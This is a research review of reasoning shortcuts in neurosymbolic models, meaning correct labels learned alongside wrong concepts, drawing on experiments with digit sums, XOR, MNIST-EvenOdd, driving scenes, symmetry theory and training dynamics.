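The addition results do contradict a random draw. A random draw from about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps would almost never pick the intended one, yet one of the 30 DeepProbLog models and about one in six of the semantic-loss models learned it. The network's architecture probably restricted which maps it could learn. Its convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, cover patches at most 22 pixels wide in an image 56 pixels wide, and a single linear layer then adds up the results. Such a network can't easily assign an arbitrary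 output to each of the hundred digit pairs, so it can readily learn far fewer maps than the formula counts.

For XOR, the networks received the true bits as input, so the intended map only had to copy three numbers, but none of the 90 models learned it. Marconato and colleagues report that the networks tended to send all vectors with the same label to a single vector. Only 4 × 4 = 16 of the 65,536 maps do this for both labels. Bortolotti and colleagues saw similar merging in models that predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and they suspect a bias towards simple maps.

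### Correct sums and wrong digits

MNIST-EvenOdd has only eight different sums in its training data, which leaves 36 maps for a shared network. Marconato and colleagues trained ten models for each setting, all with a shared network. The table gives the average F1 out of 100, first for the labels and then for the concepts:

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
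|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Concept labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 / 0.2 | 99.6 / 0.1 | 97.9 / 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 99.3 / 61.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
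| All three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

Without any additions, the models read almost every digit wrong. A map drawn at random from the 36 would do better, getting a sixth of the digits right on average, because one sixth of the maps read all the even digits correctly and one sixth read all the odd ones correctly. Ten random draws would all get every digit wrong about 2.6% of the time, yet the ten logic tensor networks got nearly every digit wrong.

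Merging explains much of this. In the runs with the highest label F1, both DeepProbLog and the logic tensor network used only three different digits as outputs. Just two of the 36 maps use so few:

| Outputs used | Which digits become which |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 | 0 and 5 become 2; 1, 2, 6 and 7 become 4; 3, 4, 8 and 9 become 6 |
| 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 5 and 6 become 3; 2, 3, 7 and 8 become 5; 4 and 9 become 7 |

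With either map, the network only has to distinguish three groups of images instead of ten. Drawing a map at random would produce one of these two in one of every 18 runs on average.

### Why the additions worked only in combination

Concept labels for 4 and 9 leave only the intended map, but alone they had almost no effect on DeepProbLog or logic tensor networks. DeepProbLog misclassified even the 4s and 9s, so it had not reached the optimum that the count describes. In logic tensor networks, the concept labels interfered with the main training objective, so Marconato and colleagues gave them a weight of only 0.01. Reconstruction reduces the 36 maps to four, but alone it didn't improve any model's concepts.

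Entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for using all ten digits equally often, was the deciding factor. Of the 36 maps, only the intended one and the one that shifts every digit by five use all ten digits. These two score equally well on entropy, and the rest score worse. Entropy regularisation therefore discourages maps that merge digits, and the labels rule out the shifted map. This fits the high concept F1 of DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks when they had both entropy regularisation and labels.

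The semantic loss behaved differently because a separate neural layer predicts the labels, and that layer can learn the correct sums even when the concepts contradict them. With concept labels alone, the model in the published confusion matrix classified 4 and 9 correctly but misclassified other digits. Under the rules, correct values for 4 and 9 determine the values of all the other digits, so these errors break the rules. A label F1 of 99.3 therefore doesn't show that the whole loss, including the penalty for breaking the rules, was near its minimum.

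Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes worked better. With one labelled image per concept value, they raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on MNIST-EvenOdd and from 25% to 94% on Kand-Logic, a task about coloured shapes. The prototypes let the labels affect training on unlabelled images too, whereas an ordinary concept loss applies only to labelled images.

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, report fewer shortcuts when each network output corresponds to exactly one logical statement. One of their tasks is MNIST-Half, for which three maps satisfy the sums. But the rules printed in the paper allow only one digit pair for each label in the data. For a label of 5, for example, the images must show a 2 and then a 3, although a 3 and then a 2 also sum to 5. This restriction reduces the count from three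 to one, so some of the improvement may come from the rules rather than the architecture.

### Sums, products and both

Marconato and colleagues also trained a shared network on just three digit pairs (0 and 1, 0 and 2, 1 and 3), with labels for the sum, the product or both. The second column counts the maps on the four digits that occur, and the others give the concept F1:

| Labels | Surviving maps | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
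|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product | 20 | 37.6 | 76.1 | 78.1 |
| Both | 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 98.3 |

The sum allows only two maps, a tenth as many as the product, but models trained on it learned much worse concepts. One is the intended map. The other is a shortcut that gets every digit wrong and merges 0 with 2, so it needs one fewer output. If training chose between the two at random, half the models would read every digit correctly. None of the model families came close to that, although DeepProbLog and the logic tensor networks also had a label F1 of only about 68, which means many of their models had not solved the sums.

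All 20 maps for the product classify the digit 0 correctly, which gives the models a better starting point. In the published confusion matrices, the semantic loss and the logic tensor networks never classify 2 correctly, but this mistake doesn't affect the products. DeepProbLog classifies only the digit 0 correctly, yet its products are perfect, so it must have swapped 1 and 3.

These differences were consistent over ten runs, with a standard deviation of the concept F1 of only 0.2 for DeepProbLog and 0.4 for logic tensor networks. Each family repeatedly reached the same solution, but the solutions differed between the two families, although they have the same deterministic optima. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that the families compute different gradients while a model is still uncertain, which can lead them to different optima.

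### Real driving scenes

On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues tested only DeepProbLog. It reached an F1 of 71.4 on the driving actions but only 39.4 on the 21 concepts. Entropy raised the concept F1 to 48.1, and concept labels raised it to 60.5 while lowering the action F1 to 68.2. An extractor trained on the concept labels alone scored 60.3, so 60.5 is about as good as this network could do with the available annotations.

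Pretraining did not prevent the problem here. The extractor used features from an object detector pretrained on everyday photos and driving scenes. Good visual features may help a network recognise a pedestrian, but they don't determine which output represents "pedestrian". For some actions, DeepProbLog still mapped all the true concept vectors to one predicted vector.

### What symmetry permits, architecture realises and optimisation selects

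*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) separates three questions: which wrong readings the rules permit, which of these an architecture can produce, and which ones training leads to. Xu trained ten shared networks on sums of two handwritten digits and ten on products. Each network saw 6,000 random pairs, with no digits left out, and reached a label accuracy above 99.8% on those pairs. Xu repeated the experiment with a separate network for each position, then tested every model on the same 2,000 new pairs.

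| Task and extractor | Both digits correct | Wrong digits, correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, shared network | 19,353 | 0 | 647 |
| Product, shared network | 19,398 | 94 | 508 |
| Sum, separate networks | 19,312 | 1 | 687 |
| Product, separate networks | 19,264 | 101 | 635 |

The errors in the third column are mistakes on individual images, such as a blurred 1 that the network reads as a 3, although Xu calls them shortcuts. The count instead concerns maps that the network applies to all images. With all hundred pairs in the data, the count is one for both tasks, whether the networks are shared or separate. All 40 models evidently learned the intended map, since they read both digits correctly in about 97% of pairs.

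All 195 errors on products occurred when the true product was 0. When one digit is 0, the product is 0 whatever the other digit is, so once the network confidently classifies that digit as 0, the label gives almost no information about the other. For any other product, a network that misreads a digit can still get the product right only if it misreads both digits and the mistakes cancel. This is rare for sums as well. If a network misreads 1.6% of digits independently, it misreads both digits in only about five of 20,000 pairs, and most of those mistakes don't cancel.

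Xu compared these results with a theory of symmetry, which concerns whether renaming the digits can turn any pair with a given label into any other with the same label. If each position can have its own renaming, this is possible for 48 of the 49 labels that have more than one digit pair. The exception is the product 0, because no renaming turns (0,0) into (0,3) without also changing the first 0. If both positions must use the same renaming, as in a shared network, it is impossible for twelve more labels. For example, (1,1) can't become (0,2), because equal digits stay equal.

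None of those twelve labels produced an error of this kind. Changing the architecture made little difference. Shared product models averaged 9.4 such errors, and models with separate networks averaged 10.1. Xu therefore concludes that symmetry can be used to identify where errors could occur, but not to predict which of them will.

Two further tests support the explanation based on zero. When Xu renamed the digits in the product rule so that 7 took over the role of 0, all 33 errors occurred at 7. Xu also simulated independent mistakes at each model's own error rates. Almost all the simulated errors that kept the label occurred at 0, but there were only 6.2 per model, compared with 9.4 real ones. So the rule explains where the errors occur, while training seems to make them about 50% more common than they would be if mistakes were independent.

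In another of Xu's experiments, two objects each have one of two colours, one of three shapes and one of two materials, and the label indicates whether the objects match on all three. Swapping the two colour names for both objects preserves every label. If the data contain every combination, the count is 2 × 6 × 2 = 24, whether the objects share heads or have separate ones. Across 20 models and 30,000 matching pairs, Xu found 20,223 cases (about 67%) with wrong concepts and a correct label.

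Xu used artificial inputs with enough noise to make errors common, so noise, rather than wrong maps, may explain some of these cases. But noise that affects only one object usually breaks the match. To preserve the label, the network has to misread both objects in the same way, as a map with swapped names does.

### How training can settle on the wrong explanation

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that standard gradient training has no mechanism for escaping a shortcut, because the shortcut already maximizes the label likelihood. Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, study how training reaches a shortcut. In their simplified model, the features are fixed and all concepts are yes-or-no. An explanation assigns concept values to the whole training set in a way that satisfies the rules. At each step, the training target is the average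 of the explanations, weighted by their current probability.

Suppose there are four concept values in two pairs, and the rules allow three explanations: all four values are right, only the first pair is wrong, or only the second pair is wrong. All four predictions initially favor the wrong values. If the model learns both pairs equally fast, it ends up with all four right. If it learns the first pair more slowly, its predictions for the second pair become right while those for the first still favor the wrong values. The model then gives the explanation in which only the first pair is wrong a higher probability than the correct one, so training reinforces it.

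Gao and Jiang prove that two training runs with the same labels, loss and starting point can arrive at different explanations. The runs differ only in how a correction to one prediction affects the others, which depends on the features and the optimiser. In their experiments with images, training with SGD and with Adam led to different explanations from the same supervision.

In their model, an explanation attracts all nearby states only if it differs from every other explanation in at least two concept values. XOR meets this condition because changing a single bit changes the label, so its wrong explanations attract training just as the correct one does. If all explanations differ in at least two values, training also can't switch to another explanation once the predictions satisfy all the rules with a joint probability above one half. Changing the optimiser after that doesn't help, provided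 the step size stays within certain limits.

Their last result concerns tasks where a shared extractor can realise only the true explanation. Even then, training can converge to a state that breaks some rules and gets concepts wrong. A count of one rules out wrong optima but doesn't guarantee that training reaches the right one. The 2023 experiments on XOR and addition hide such failures because Marconato and colleagues kept only models with a likelihood of at least 0.95.

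### Does a larger count make shortcuts more likely?

Among tasks with a count above one, these experiments give no evidence that a lower count leads to better concepts. Digit addition has far more maps than three-bit XOR, but only the addition models found the intended one. The concepts learned from the sum, which allows two maps, were worse than those learned from the product, which allows 20. On MNIST-EvenOdd, using reconstruction to reduce the count from 36 to four changed nothing.

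This evidence is limited because the tasks differ in their data and networks as well as in the count. The number of different outputs a map uses seems a better guide to what networks learn than the number of maps. The XOR models, the best runs on MNIST-EvenOdd and the models trained on sums all favoured maps that merge concepts and so use fewer outputs. But this doesn't explain why DeepProbLog swapped 1 and 3 in the product task, since the swap uses as many outputs as the correct reading.

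Going from one map to more than one matters much more. When the count was one, near-optimal models learned no shortcuts on XOR and addition. Adding products to sums raised the concept F1 from 0 to over 98 in all three families. Training can still fail with a count of one, as it did on MNIST-EvenOdd with concept labels, but then part of the training loss stays above its minimum. With a count of two, a model can reach the minimum loss and still get every digit wrong.
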